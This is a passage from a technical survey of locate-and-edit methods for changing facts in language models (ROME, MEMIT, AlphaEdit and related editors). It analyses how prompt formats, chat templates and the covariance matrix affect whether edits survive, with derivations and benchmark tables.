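| Cosine between keys for the same subject in different forms | 0.88 to 0.92 | above 0.84 |
| Cosine between keys for different subjects | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Deviation with the covariance matrix | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts edited jointly | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Tolerance, one isolated fact | 92.9 | 10.2 |

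The three forms are a statement, a natural question and an instructed query. The Qwen figures come from 200 samples. For joint edits, the average deviation exceeds the average tolerance on both models.

Liu and colleagues call this a deterministic cause of failure, which is too strong. Their tolerance test requires the new answer to keep a probability of at least 0.9 in more than nine out of ten trials. An edit can fail this test and still leave the new answer much more probable than any other. If crossing the boundary always caused failure, we would expect most instructed queries to fail on Qwen2.5, but MEMIT-Merge scored 75.5 on them.

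### Does the covariance matrix amplify the shift?

Liu and colleagues explain the size of the deviation with the "Covariance Trap". They argue that the two keys still match, because the high cosines imply that the shift δ between them is small. But C⁻¹ has very large eigenvalues in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so multiplying by it enlarges even a small component of δ in those directions. The matrix meant to protect other knowledge therefore makes the edit oversensitive to changes in wording.

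For a single edited key, the deviation is

D = ‖v* − W k*‖ · |k*ᵀ C₀⁻¹ δ| / (1 + k*ᵀ C₀⁻¹ k*),

which is the length of the edit vector times the change in the recalled fraction f. As before, only the part of the shift that lies along C⁻¹k* matters. A large eigenvalue of C⁻¹ matters only if k* itself has a component in that direction, and the same eigenvalue then also enlarges the denominator. Suppose one rarely used direction dominates both. The loss is then simply the relative change of the key in that direction, so a 10% change removes 10% of the edit, however large the eigenvalue is.

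Liu and colleagues' derivation drops this dependence. They assume that k*ᵀC⁻¹δ is approximately zero, reasoning that changes in wording are unrelated to the subject, and then estimate the deviation as the length of C⁻¹δ. But if k*ᵀC⁻¹δ is zero, so is the numerator of D, and the whole edit survives the change of format. The assumption therefore rules out the trap that the derivation is supposed to establish.

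The covariance matrix C can still make an edit more sensitive to a particular shift, as the two-dimensional example showed earlier, but the measured effect on real prompts is modest. Replacing C with the identity lowered the deviation by a third on Qwen2.5 and by about 15% on Llama-3.1, where the deviation remained above the tolerance for joint edits. Some of this reduction could come from a change in edit strength, because MEMIT normally multiplies C by a large weight, and replacing C changes how strongly MEMIT writes the edit.

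### How much of an isolated edit survives

We can estimate the loss from the two deviations. Without the covariance matrix, f is close to the cosine, provided that the two keys have similar lengths and the layer writes nearly the whole edit. A cosine of 0.90 then means a loss of 10%. If 10% of the edit vector has a length of 17.4, the whole vector has a length of about 174, and the deviation of 26.1 measured with the covariance matrix is 15% of it. At its usual setting, MEMIT writes only about half of an edit in one layer, so the loss is about 30% of what the layer writes for the original statement.

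On Qwen2.5, an edit should keep about 70% to 85% of its original strength when the prompt changes from a statement to a question or instruction. This is a rough estimate from averages. An isolated edit should tolerate such a loss, since in the earlier Space Needle example, Paris stayed ahead of Seattle until f fell to 0.36.

The tolerance figures support the same conclusion, since 26.1 is only 28% of the 92.9 that an isolated edit can tolerate. Alone, they would be weaker evidence, because random noise is a milder test than a lower f.

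Liu and colleagues agree that isolated edits should survive, and suggest this is because the model has overfitted and tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) supports this view by testing positive and negated edits with both positive and negated queries. An editor that had really taught the model a fact should score very low when only the edit or only the query is negated. The paper concludes from these mismatched pairs that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts.

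ROME's mechanism would naturally produce such a shortcut. A "not" after the subject's name can't change the key, so the edit applies in full to the negated query. The key's insensitivity to later words also helps an edit keep working when the format changes.

Joint edits are more fragile mainly because they tolerate less shift in the key. The tolerance falls to a quarter of its former size on Qwen2.5 and a sixth on Llama-3.1. The shift between two unedited keys depends on the prompts, not on how many facts the editor inserts. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower tolerance to the value vector, which has to work for several relations at once. They found that the gradients for different facts about one subject were nearly perpendicular, so few vectors satisfy all of them.

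One of their examples fits this explanation. They edited Qwen2.5 to place Imo State, which is in Nigeria, in the Welsh county borough of Merthyr Tydfil, and to give it a new capital (Metz), a longitude of about 17 and a latitude of about 48. When asked in the chat template where Imo State is, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge answered that it is in the Silesian part of Poland. If the edit had missed the key, we would expect the answer to be Nigeria. The new coordinates are near Bratislava, which is much closer to Silesia than to Wales. The model may therefore have retrieved the shared value vector and decoded the wrong mixture of facts from it, though one example isn't enough to establish this.

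### Questions that are difficult even when the key matches

Some edits made with a question fail on that same question. Park and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and counted an edit as successful only if the output contained the new object and never mentioned the old one. MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of the editing prompts from CounterFact, which are statements, but on only 48.7% of those from ZsRE, which are questions. They tested each edit with the prompt used to make it, so the words before the subject did not change, and key drift is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

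*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) describes a similar case. Its benchmark, QAEdit, takes questions that Llama-2-7b-chat answered wrongly, uses editing to correct the answers, and tests the edited model with a standard question-answering framework. Editing methods performed worse on QAEdit than on the usual benchmarks. But QAEdit uses the questions as editing prompts, so a switch from statement to question can't be the cause.

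### High cosines and low whitened similarities

Liu and colleagues report cosines of about 0.9, while Yan and colleagues report whitened similarities on Llama-2-7B that were below 0.4 for most rephrased names and between 0.2 and 0.9 after long text. These figures can both be correct, because whitening changes how much each direction counts in the similarity.

Suppose that a tenth of the directions in a key carry 90% of its squared length, and that a change of wording leaves those directions untouched. In the other nine-tenths, the new key keeps only 20% of its agreement with the old one. If the two keys have the same length, their cosine is

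0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

After whitening, every direction counts about equally, so the normalised whitened similarity is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The same two keys are almost identical by cosine similarity, but an edit stored under the first would lose 72% of its strength at the second. The high cosines therefore don't rule out a failure to match the key.

However, the mismatch between the two measures is probably smaller in Liu and colleagues' data. In this example, removing the covariance matrix would cut the loss from 72% to 8%, a factor of nine, whereas they measured a factor of 1.5 on Qwen2.5, or about 3 after correcting for the strength of the edit.

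The texts also explain much of the difference. Yan and colleagues replaced the subject's name with another name in their rephrasing test, whereas a question or instruction about the same fact normally keeps it. In Liu and colleagues' example, the relation also comes before the name in every form, as in the statement "The CEO of Apple is" and the question "Who is the CEO of Apple?" The words just before "Apple" are the same, which should keep the keys similar. An edit made with "Apple's CEO is" would be a harder test. Yan and colleagues' test with long passages is a closer comparison because it kept the name, and our estimate of 0.7 to 0.85 lies within the range they found.

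The cosines may also not include the effect of a chat template. Liu and colleagues illustrate the key measurement with a plain-text instruction, "Please answer the question without any explanation", followed by the question. They show the full template when describing the queries that tested the edits. If they computed the keys without the template, the figure of 0.88 to 0.92 covers only questions and instructions.

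### The same context as plain text and as a user's message

The most controlled evidence on templates comes from CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), a benchmark Park and colleagues built to test edits in context. Before the editing prompt of each CounterFact record, it adds a sentence meant to steer the model away from the new fact.

To find distracting words, they looked up the items that the Wikidata knowledge base links directly to the subject, the old object or the new object. Rare words distracted more than common ones. In a trial with MEMIT and words linked to the old object, success was 72.7% after sentences with rare words and 88.0% after sentences with common ones. So they took the ten rarest words for each entity and kept the five closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each of these, normally without naming the subject or either object.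 For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence linked to the old object is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. The dataset has 314,385 such sentences for 21,782 facts.

Park and colleagues then presented the same contexts in two ways. In the plain version, the context comes directly before the editing prompt. In the chat version, the context is the user's message, and the editing prompt is the start of the model's reply. In their example, a user remarks on the design of a new iPhone case, and the model continues a reply that begins "Tim Cook is employed by". The subject appears in the model's turn, and the user doesn't ask about it.

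They also ran a control with random contexts in place of those linked to the subject, the old object and the new object. These are the success rates for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Context before the editing prompt | Plain text | User's message | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked to the subject | 89.6 | 85.0 | −4.6 |
| Linked to the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 | −12.6 |
| Linked to the new object | 88.7 | 85.4 | −3.3 |
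| Random, in place of subject contexts | 94.6 | 89.2 | −5.4 |
| Random, in place of old-object contexts | 92.4 | 87.4 | −5.0 |
| Random, in place of new-object contexts | 93.4 | 89.7 | −3.7 |

An edit counts as successful here if the model's next ten tokens contain the new object and not the old one. When the window is 50 tokens, the success rate after plain contexts linked to the old object falls from 86.5% to 72.7%, because the model has more chances to return to the old answer.

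Moving the context into the user's turn causes a loss of about 3 to 5 points in every row except the one for contexts linked to the old object, where the loss is almost 13. Even when the key matches, such contexts can bring back the old answer through attention, as explicit mentions of it do. When Park and colleagues kept these sentences but replaced the linked words with random ones, the loss shrank to 3.0 points. Only the loss with random contexts, which averages 4.7 points, could reasonably be due to key drift.

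Even that loss could occur without any change in the key, because the chat version draws more on what the user has written, including irrelevant text. Park and colleagues measured how often the linked word received more attention than any other word in the context when the model produced its answer. In the MEMIT-edited model, the chat version raised this share from 59% to 70% for contexts linked to the old object, and the corresponding share from 45% to 61% for random contexts. The unedited model showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that training on users' preferences causes the extra attention, but they didn't test this.

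They didn't measure the keys either, and they applied MEMIT only to layer 3, where drift should be smaller than in deeper layers.

Other editors responded differently to the same change with random contexts:

| Editor | Average success, plain text | Average success, user's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| PMET | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| JEEP | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| EMMET | 93.4 | 93.3 |

PMET and JEEP are variants of MEMIT that edit more layers. EMMET edits layer 5, where its keys should shift at least as much as MEMIT's do at layer 3, yet its success rate barely fell. The most likely reason is that its edits are far stronger. After the 1,000 edits, the EMMET model's average score on five tests of general ability had fallen from 49.9 to 7.4. A model damaged this badly may produce the new object in almost any context, so EMMET's stable success rate doesn't mean that its keys are stable.

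### Template ablations in fine-tuning

A template can also affect edits that don't use a subject key. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, used long free-form texts to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both with and without its chat template. One of their methods, AdaLoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct text.

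For AdaLoRA, the template helped most on paraphrased questions, raising the score from 33.1 to 75.2. The score on the original questions rose from 95.1 to 100.0, and the overall score, which includes unrelated knowledge, rose from 56.3 to 70.6.

Xiong and colleagues report an even larger overall gain for direct fine-tuning, from 43.2 to 71.3, but that gain is doubtful. All eight numbers in the row without a template exactly match those they give elsewhere for the editor AlphaEdit on a different model and dataset. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the AdaLoRA results.

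Xiong and colleagues also ran ROME and MEMIT, but their template comparison covers only the two fine-tuning methods. Neither fine-tuning method stores a fact under an estimated key, so the AdaLoRA gain can't come from a better match between k* and k′. The gain suggests that instruction-tuned models are sensitive to format in general. If ROME performed better with a template, that alone wouldn't show that key drift caused the difference.

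### The missing measurement

Researchers could test this directly by asking a model the same question about the Space Needle with and without its template, reading the key at "Needle" in each edited layer, and calculating f for both. Keeping the wording the same would separate the effect of the markers from that of the question. They could then add a system message, and finally replace the templated key with k* to see how many failed edits recover.

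*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) used a similar restoration test on editors that learn long texts by next-token prediction. Models recalled facts from late in an edited text poorly when questioned without the preceding passage, and recall returned when the researchers put the passage back. This shows that an edit can depend on the text that came before it during editing, but the experiment used different editors and didn't measure subject keys. For ROME and MEMIT, the closest evidence is still Liu and colleagues' comparison of statements, questions and instructions.

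## What a covariance matrix taken from Wikipedia protects and what it misses

ROME and MEMIT estimate the subject key from a few short prefixes, but they compute the covariance matrix C from tens of millions of tokens of Wikipedia. C limits an edit's side effects and helps determine which versions of the subject key will retrieve the edited fact. Both effects depend on the text used to compute C. Models edited with a Wikipedia-based C can lose most of their ability to solve maths problems or write code while keeping much of their general knowledge.

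### Computing the matrix

To compute C for a layer, the editor runs Wikipedia articles through the unedited model, records the vector k that enters W at each token, and averages the products kkᵀ. In an article about the Space Needle, every "the" and comma contributes a key, just as "Needle" does. C therefore describes the keys of ordinary encyclopedic prose rather than listing stored facts.

Descriptions of the sample size seem to conflict. Meng and colleagues refer to 100,000 samples of the key vector for ROME, whereas *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT uses about 44 million keys per edited layer. A "sample" is probably an article. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the standard matrix from 100,000 Wikipedia articles containing about 54.8 million tokens, or 548 per article. Gupta and colleagues' figure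 works out to 440 tokens per article, and a different tokenizer or length limit could easily explain the difference.

The confusion has spread to later work, including *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the stored keys as a matrix with 100,000 columns, one for each fact triple from Wikipedia. That sample would be much smaller than the one the standard procedure uses, and of a different kind.

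### How much text is enough

Collecting 44 million keys per layer for the six layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J takes a total of about 36 hours on a single GPU. Gupta and colleagues asked how much smaller they could make the sample.

The lower limit comes from the need to invert C. Each product kkᵀ has rank one, so an average of n of them has rank at most n. C is invertible only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. (MEMIT can manage with one fewer, because the edited key adds a product of its own.)

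Editing scores were worse at this minimum. With twice the minimum, about 12,800 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 32,000 for GPT-J, they were nearly the same as with the full 44 million tokens. Llama-2-7B needed more, and for small batches of edits its matrix sometimes couldn't be inverted, which suggests that many of the sampled keys were nearly redundant. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the original sample.

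A small sample is risky because C⁻¹ magnifies errors in directions where C underestimates the variation. If the keys were independent and varied equally in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the lowest estimate of that variation would be 9% of its true size with a sample of twice the minimum. It would be 47% with ten times the minimum and about 98% with 44 million keys for GPT-2 XL. Real keys from the same article are correlated, so the same accuracy requires a larger sample.

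Gupta and colleagues tested single edits and batches on CounterFact, whose prompts are about encyclopedic facts. They didn't test successive edits or other abilities, so their result shows how many tokens are enough for the usual editing scores, but not whether Wikipedia is the right text. More articles reduce the sampling error but can't supply the keys that a model computes when it reads a Python function.

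### Shielding other text and detecting the subject

An edit's effect on any text is proportional to the recalled fraction f, so the average of f² over a body of text measures how much the edit disturbs that text. ROME minimizes this average over the text used to estimate C, while keeping f = 1 at the subject key.

The earlier two-entry example, where f was (0.1x + y)/2 for a key (x, y), shows what happens to text that C leaves out. Suppose that the second entry, which is typically about 1 in Wikipedia, is typically about 5 in code. The detector relies heavily on this entry, so the edit responds strongly to code. If the editor instead computes C from equal amounts of both kinds of text, the diagonal of C changes from 100 and 1 to 100 and 13, and the results change as follows:

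| Text behind C | Average f² on Wikipedia | Average f² on code | f at the shifted key (10, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia only | 0.50 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Half Wikipedia, half code | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Including code reduces the disturbance to code by 85%, but it increases the disturbance to Wikipedia text by almost three quarters. It also makes the edit less sensitive to this shift in the subject key. It could make the edit more sensitive to other shifts, since C⁻¹ can amplify or suppress a difference between prompts.

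An editor might also try to protect code by giving more weight to output changes that matter for programming. Kwon and colleagues prove that this has no effect on an edit with an exact constraint like ROME's. For a single fact, this is because every disturbance is a multiple of the same edit vector, so a new weighting multiplies the total damage by a constant and leaves the best detector unchanged. Once the editor has chosen the subject key and the value vector, the text to be preserved affects the update only through C.

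### AlphaEdit's approximate null space

AlphaEdit is meant to keep the layer's outputs for the stored keys unchanged. Fang and colleagues confine the edit to directions in which C is zero, though in practice they accept every eigenvector of C with an eigenvalue below 0.01. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, P = UUᵀ projects a key onto their span, and AlphaEdit adds DP to the weights instead of D. If P mapped every stored key to zero, the layer's outputs for those keys would not change.

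For the first edit to a model, the recalled fraction is

f = k*ᵀPk′ / (1 + k*ᵀPk*).

An AlphaEdit update therefore responds only to the part of the subject's key that lies in directions Wikipedia text hardly uses. Other kinds of text that do use these directions are not protected from the edit.

After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large drop for a method meant to preserve existing knowledge.

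*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) gives one reason the protection fails. C is computed from so many tokens that it normally has no zero eigenvalues, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore uses directions that are rare in Wikipedia but not absent, and each edit slightly changes the protected outputs. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, this change kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT.

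We can bound the leakage from one edit. The detector in the formula above has length at most 1/2, and no direction it uses has an eigenvalue above 0.01. The average squared change to the protected outputs is therefore at most 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025 times the squared length of the edit vector, so a typical change is at most 5% of that vector's length. If 2,000 edits each reached this limit in unrelated directions, the total change would be about √2000 × 5% ≈ 2.2 times the length of a typical edit vector.

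BetaEdit keeps the projection but restores the penalty for changing the stored keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues tested it by making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Afterwards, BetaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 73.2%, while AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's had dropped to zero. AlphaEdit was already at zero after 5,000 edits, when a version of MEMIT that also protected earlier edits was at 87.1%. On GPT-J, BetaEdit finished only slightly ahead of AlphaEdit, at 86.0% to 82.6%.

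Removing the restored penalty made BetaEdit fail completely on Llama-3 and Qwen3 within 5,000 edits, so the leakage matters in those models. But removing the protection of earlier edits did the same on CounterFact, so a better null space alone isn't enough. BetaEdit still gets its stored keys from general text sampled in advance, so it can repair protection that C was supposed to give but doesn't extend it to text that C never included.

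### Wikipedia against the pretraining mixture

Kwon and colleagues tested whether computing C from better-chosen text would help. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one MEMIT batch to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is public, and repeated the edits with C computed from different texts. They measured what remained of the model's other abilities with GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

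| Text behind C | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (unedited model) | – | – | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia, standard version | 44.3 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma corpus | 38.3 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Pretraining mixture | 38.6 | 45.5 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Text written by the model | 38.6 | 42.9 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

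With the standard Wikipedia matrix, the model lost more than half of its score on GSM8K and nearly two thirds on HumanEval, but only about a tenth on MMLU. Using a matrix computed from the pretraining mixture recovered 13 points on GSM8K and 10 on HumanEval, but the model remained far below its original scores on both, so the choice of text explains only part of the damage.

However, the code in the full mixture can't explain most of the gain in programming. For the Dolma row, Kwon and colleagues used only the Wikipedia articles in Dolma, a public training corpus, so the text behind this matrix contains no more code than the text behind the standard one. The model solved 23 HumanEval tasks with the standard matrix, 38 (23.2%) with the Dolma articles and 39 with the full mixture.

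Kwon and colleagues see the continued losses with the Dolma articles as proof that encyclopedic text is the problem. That fits the maths results, where the articles gained only 2.6 of the 13.3 points gained with the mixture, but not the programming results.

Other differences between the matrices may have helped. Generalization fell by about 6 points with both the Dolma articles and the mixture, which suggests that the edits were weaker or narrower and so did less harm. Kwon and colleagues also used 54.8 million tokens for the standard matrix but only 100,000 for each of the mixture's five components. If they used the same small sample for the Dolma articles, the two matrices with similar HumanEval scores would also have similar sample sizes. Chance may explain part of the gap too, because 15 tasks out of 164 is only about two standard errors.

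The mixture also contains little code or maths. By weight, it is about 95% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% maths and 0.1% Wikipedia. Even a small share can matter, because C⁻¹ is most sensitive to changes in C along directions where C is small. In the two-entry example, making code 2.1% of the text would lower the average f² on code from 6.5 to about 4.3. But the web pages also contain maths and code, and this experiment can't separate the effect of the web pages from that of the specialised components.

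### Text written by the model itself

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Moir, Kwon and colleagues compute C from text generated by the unedited model. The model generates 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, each starting from a token picked at random from its vocabulary. This produced 17 million tokens for OLMo-2 and about 25 million for Qwen3-8B, fewer than in the standard Wikipedia sample. Generating them takes about two hours per model.

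The random first token adds variety. When OLMo-2 started from only its usual start token, more than half of the passages opened with the chat marker for the assistant's turn, and many continued as step-by-step solutions or refusals. With a random first token, the passages included SQL queries, web pages, proofs and French prose. Averaged over four batch sizes, the combined preservation score was 0.544 with only the start token, 0.607 with one random token and 0.565 with four. Four random tokens probably did worse than one because such nonsense is rare in the model's training data.

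On OLMo-2, a covariance matrix computed from the model's own text preserved maths as well as one computed from the pretraining mixture, and programming slightly better. Its advantage over the Wikipedia matrix depended on the number of edits. After 1,000 edits, the model scored 34.1% on HumanEval with the Wikipedia matrix and 29.8% with the matrix from its own text. After 5,000, it scored about 5% or below on GSM8K with all three matrices.

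Kwon and colleagues argue that self-generated text can match or beat the original training data because later training on instructions and preferences has changed how the model processes text. As evidence, they measured how predictable different documents are to OLMo-2. Its own passages scored similarly to the instruction and preference data, while Wikipedia was three to four times further away. This is weak support for a claim about keys, because two equally predictable documents can produce quite different keys, and any model's own writing is likely to be predictable to it.

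### The cost in edit quality

The most striking result comes from Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K with self-generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia, compared with 88.2% before editing. But many of the edits had failed. With the Wikipedia matrix, efficacy was only 38.8% at this point, measured as the share of the new objects' tokens that the model ranked first. Smaller batches and successive edits show the trade-off more clearly:

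| AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B | Text behind C | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 edits at once | Wikipedia | 80.9 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 12.4 |
| 5,000 edits at once | Model's own | 72.8 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 74.6 |
| 10,000 edits at once | Wikipedia | 62.0 | 59.1 | 48.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 edits at once | Model's own | 47.4 | 61.9 | 66.1 | 75.9 |
| 5,000 edits one at a time | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 0.2 |
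| 5,000 edits one at a time | Model's own | 85.3 | 36.9 | 60.9 | 56.5 |

With 10,000 edits at once, the self-generated matrix lowered efficacy by nearly 15 points. The GSM8K score of the model edited with it also rose, from 74.6% with 5,000 edits to 79.9% with 20,000. More edits should do more damage, so the editor probably wrote each one more weakly in larger batches. Part of the main result may therefore reflect edits that hardly took effect.

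Weaker edits can't explain all of these results, though. In the one-at-a-time test, self-generated text gave higher efficacy and a far better GSM8K score, but specificity fell by 20 points. This is the trade-off from the two-entry example, where a matrix that covers more kinds of text protects encyclopedic text less. Specificity also fell in the same test on OLMo-2 (from 60.5% to 45.1%) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 53.6% to 43.3%).

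The clearest improvement came with MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B. After 2,000 edits in one batch, the GSM8K score was 37.5% with a matrix from self-generated text and 4.0% with one from Wikipedia. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were also one or two points higher with self-generated text. Kwon and colleagues conclude that their matrix is on average a strict improvement in edit quality too. That is true here, but not for the MEMIT batches on OLMo-2 and Qwen3, where efficacy fell by 1 to 8 points.

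Using a Wikipedia matrix doesn't always damage maths performance. With AlphaEdit on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, GSM8K stayed above 70% after 20,000 edits whichever text the matrix came from, although efficacy with the Wikipedia matrix was only 25% and 39%. AlphaEdit's threshold may also affect the comparison, because changing the text changes the eigenvalues of C and therefore how many directions fall below the threshold and remain open to editing. A fairer test would adjust the threshold, or the weight on C in MEMIT, until both matrices gave the same efficacy, and then compare the damage.

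### Matching C to the text met in use

C also affects recall, as the last column of the two-entry example showed. The most direct evidence comes from masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens and so read text with gaps in it while answering. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, matched C to this condition by hiding between 15% and 75% of the tokens in WikiText-103 passages at random and collecting keys only at the tokens that remained visible.

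They then edited the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with a version of ROME, changing only the matrix:

| Matrix | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Neighbouring facts intact | Unrelated text unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (identity) | 97.2 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 83.4 |
| C from complete text | 97.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| C from partly hidden text | 98.1 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 89.9 |

Matching C to the inputs seen during decoding raised paraphrase success by 2.6 points. Edit strength is less likely to explain this gain than it was in the MEMIT experiments, because multiplying C by a constant has no effect in ROME. More likely, the detector's direction changed so that it responds better to the keys that paraphrases produce. Guo and colleagues could test this by comparing the recalled fractions for the same paraphrases under all three matrices. The gain is modest and comes from one model, so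 it needs to be replicated in other models.

In the first row, removing C lowered paraphrase success by almost 6 points, whereas in the earlier comparison of statements and instructions, removing it made edits slightly less sensitive to the form of the prompt. Whether C helps or hurts recall seems to depend on how stable the directions it favours are when the wording changes.

Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that the text used to estimate C can affect recall in ordinary language models too. After 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, efficacy was about 98% whether C came from self-generated text or Wikipedia. Generalization was 49.5% with self-generated text and 38.8% with Wikipedia, while specificity was 59.5% with self-generated text and 75.0% with Wikipedia. We would expect these differences if the detector built with self-generated text responded to more ways of asking about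 the Space Needle but also to more questions about other landmarks.

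## Ways to make the key match, and what they cost

Adding a prefix at test time makes edits to first-token subjects work, but only someone who controls the prompt can do this. Researchers have also changed the editors. They have used prefixes that mention the fact, trained a correction to the keys, replaced the matrix C, removed the part of the keys that many names share, and put copies of the edit in several layers. For most of these experiments, they report success rates rather than recalled fractions, so we have to infer how much of each gain came from a better-matched key.

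### Prefixes that mention the fact

CoRE (Context Robust Editing), the editor that Park and colleagues tested on CHED, keeps MEMIT's update but changes its prefixes. It places 15 sentences before the editing prompt, five built around the subject (the Space Needle, say), five around the old object (Seattle) and five around the new one (Paris).

The full version of CoRE also adds a penalty when it optimises v*. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the hidden states that the model computes after different prefixes, so it favours a v* that works in much the same way in every context. A reduced version, CoRE-p, has the new prefixes but not the penalty. These are the scores after 1,000 edits:

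| Model | Editor | No context | Context linked to old object | Context naming old object | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3 | CoRE-p | 92.7 | 80.1 | 49.8 | 79.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3 | CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 34.8 |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 86.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 72.3 | 25.9 |
| Mistral | CoRE-p | 86.6 | 74.2 | 58.8 | 71.8 | 24.2 |
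| Mistral | CoRE | 88.3 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 25.6 |

On Llama-3, the new prefixes raise success by 7.4 points after a context linked to the old object, but by only 1.8 points without a context. We would expect this pattern if the prefixes made the key better match prompts with related text. But CoRE also uses the prefixes to optimise v*, and a better value vector could produce it too. Researchers could separate the two effects by using the new prefixes for the key alone and then for the value alone.

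The penalty offers a partial answer, because it can change v* but not the key. For contexts linked to the old object, it adds another 3.0 points on Llama-3 and 5.6 on Mistral. The prefixes alone added only 3.2 on Mistral, and generalization on that model doesn't improve until the penalty is included. Changing only the value can therefore remove much of the sensitivity to context, either because the value caused that sensitivity or because a better value compensates for a low f.

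CoRE's success also drops less than MEMIT's in the chat format, although its prefixes don't seem to include any chat markers. When Park and colleagues moved random contexts into the user's message, CoRE's average success fell 3.2 points, from 96.2% to 93.0%, while MEMIT's fell 4.7. Stronger edits are a more likely explanation for this than keys that match the chat template.

Park and colleagues suggest that CoRE works by directing attention away from distracting words. But with plain contexts linked to the old object, the linked word received the most attention in 57.8% of cases with CoRE and 59.1% with MEMIT, a difference that seems too small to explain a 7-point gain in the corresponding success rate.

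The extra prefixes should make each edit slower to compute, but specificity stays within two points of MEMIT's on both models.

### An adapter that corrects the key

Yan and colleagues leave the edit as it is and change the keys that reach it. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) puts a small trained network, called an adapter, in front of the edited matrix. The adapter replaces each key k with

k̂ = k + g(k) p(k).

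The projection p(k) is a vector that moves the key, and the gate g(k) is a single number that controls whether the key moves. If g(k) is below a threshold of 0.9, the key doesn't change. Ideally, the gate opens at the end of "Republic of Slovenia", and the projection moves the key towards the one stored for "Slovenia".

Yan and colleagues train the adapter for ten steps on keys from other versions of the subject, without showing it the new answer. The training loss has two parts:

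−|k̂ₛᵀ C⁻¹ k*| / ‖k̂ₛ‖ + α · MSE(k̂*, k*).

The first part rewards a high whitened similarity between a corrected key k̂ₛ and the stored key k*. It divides by the length of k̂ₛ because the adapter otherwise raised the similarity by making the keys longer. The second part is the mean squared error between k* and its own corrected version, which limits how far the adapter moves the stored key.

The first part of the loss doesn't target f = 1. Among keys of a given length, this part is lowest for the key that points along C⁻¹k*, which generally isn't the direction of k*. In the earlier two-entry example, with k* = (10, 1), a key of the same length as k* pointing along C⁻¹k* would recall about five times the intended edit. The short training and the second part of the loss probably prevent this overshoot, but Yan and colleagues don't report f after the correction.

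They trained on half of the altered prompts and kept the other half unseen. These are the results for ROME on Llama-2-7B with CounterFact:

| Test prompt | ROME | ROME with adapter | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrased subject, seen in training | 61.0 | 88.0 | 27.0 |
| Rephrased subject, unseen | 62.6 | 75.5 | 12.9 |
| Shuffled subject, seen in training | 13.0 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Shuffled subject, unseen | 13.7 | 28.7 | 15.0 |
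| Long text, seen in training | 89.8 | 91.7 | 1.9 |
| Long text, unseen | 89.8 | 91.3 | 1.5 |
| Reworded prompt, same subject | 63.8 | 66.9 | 3.1 |

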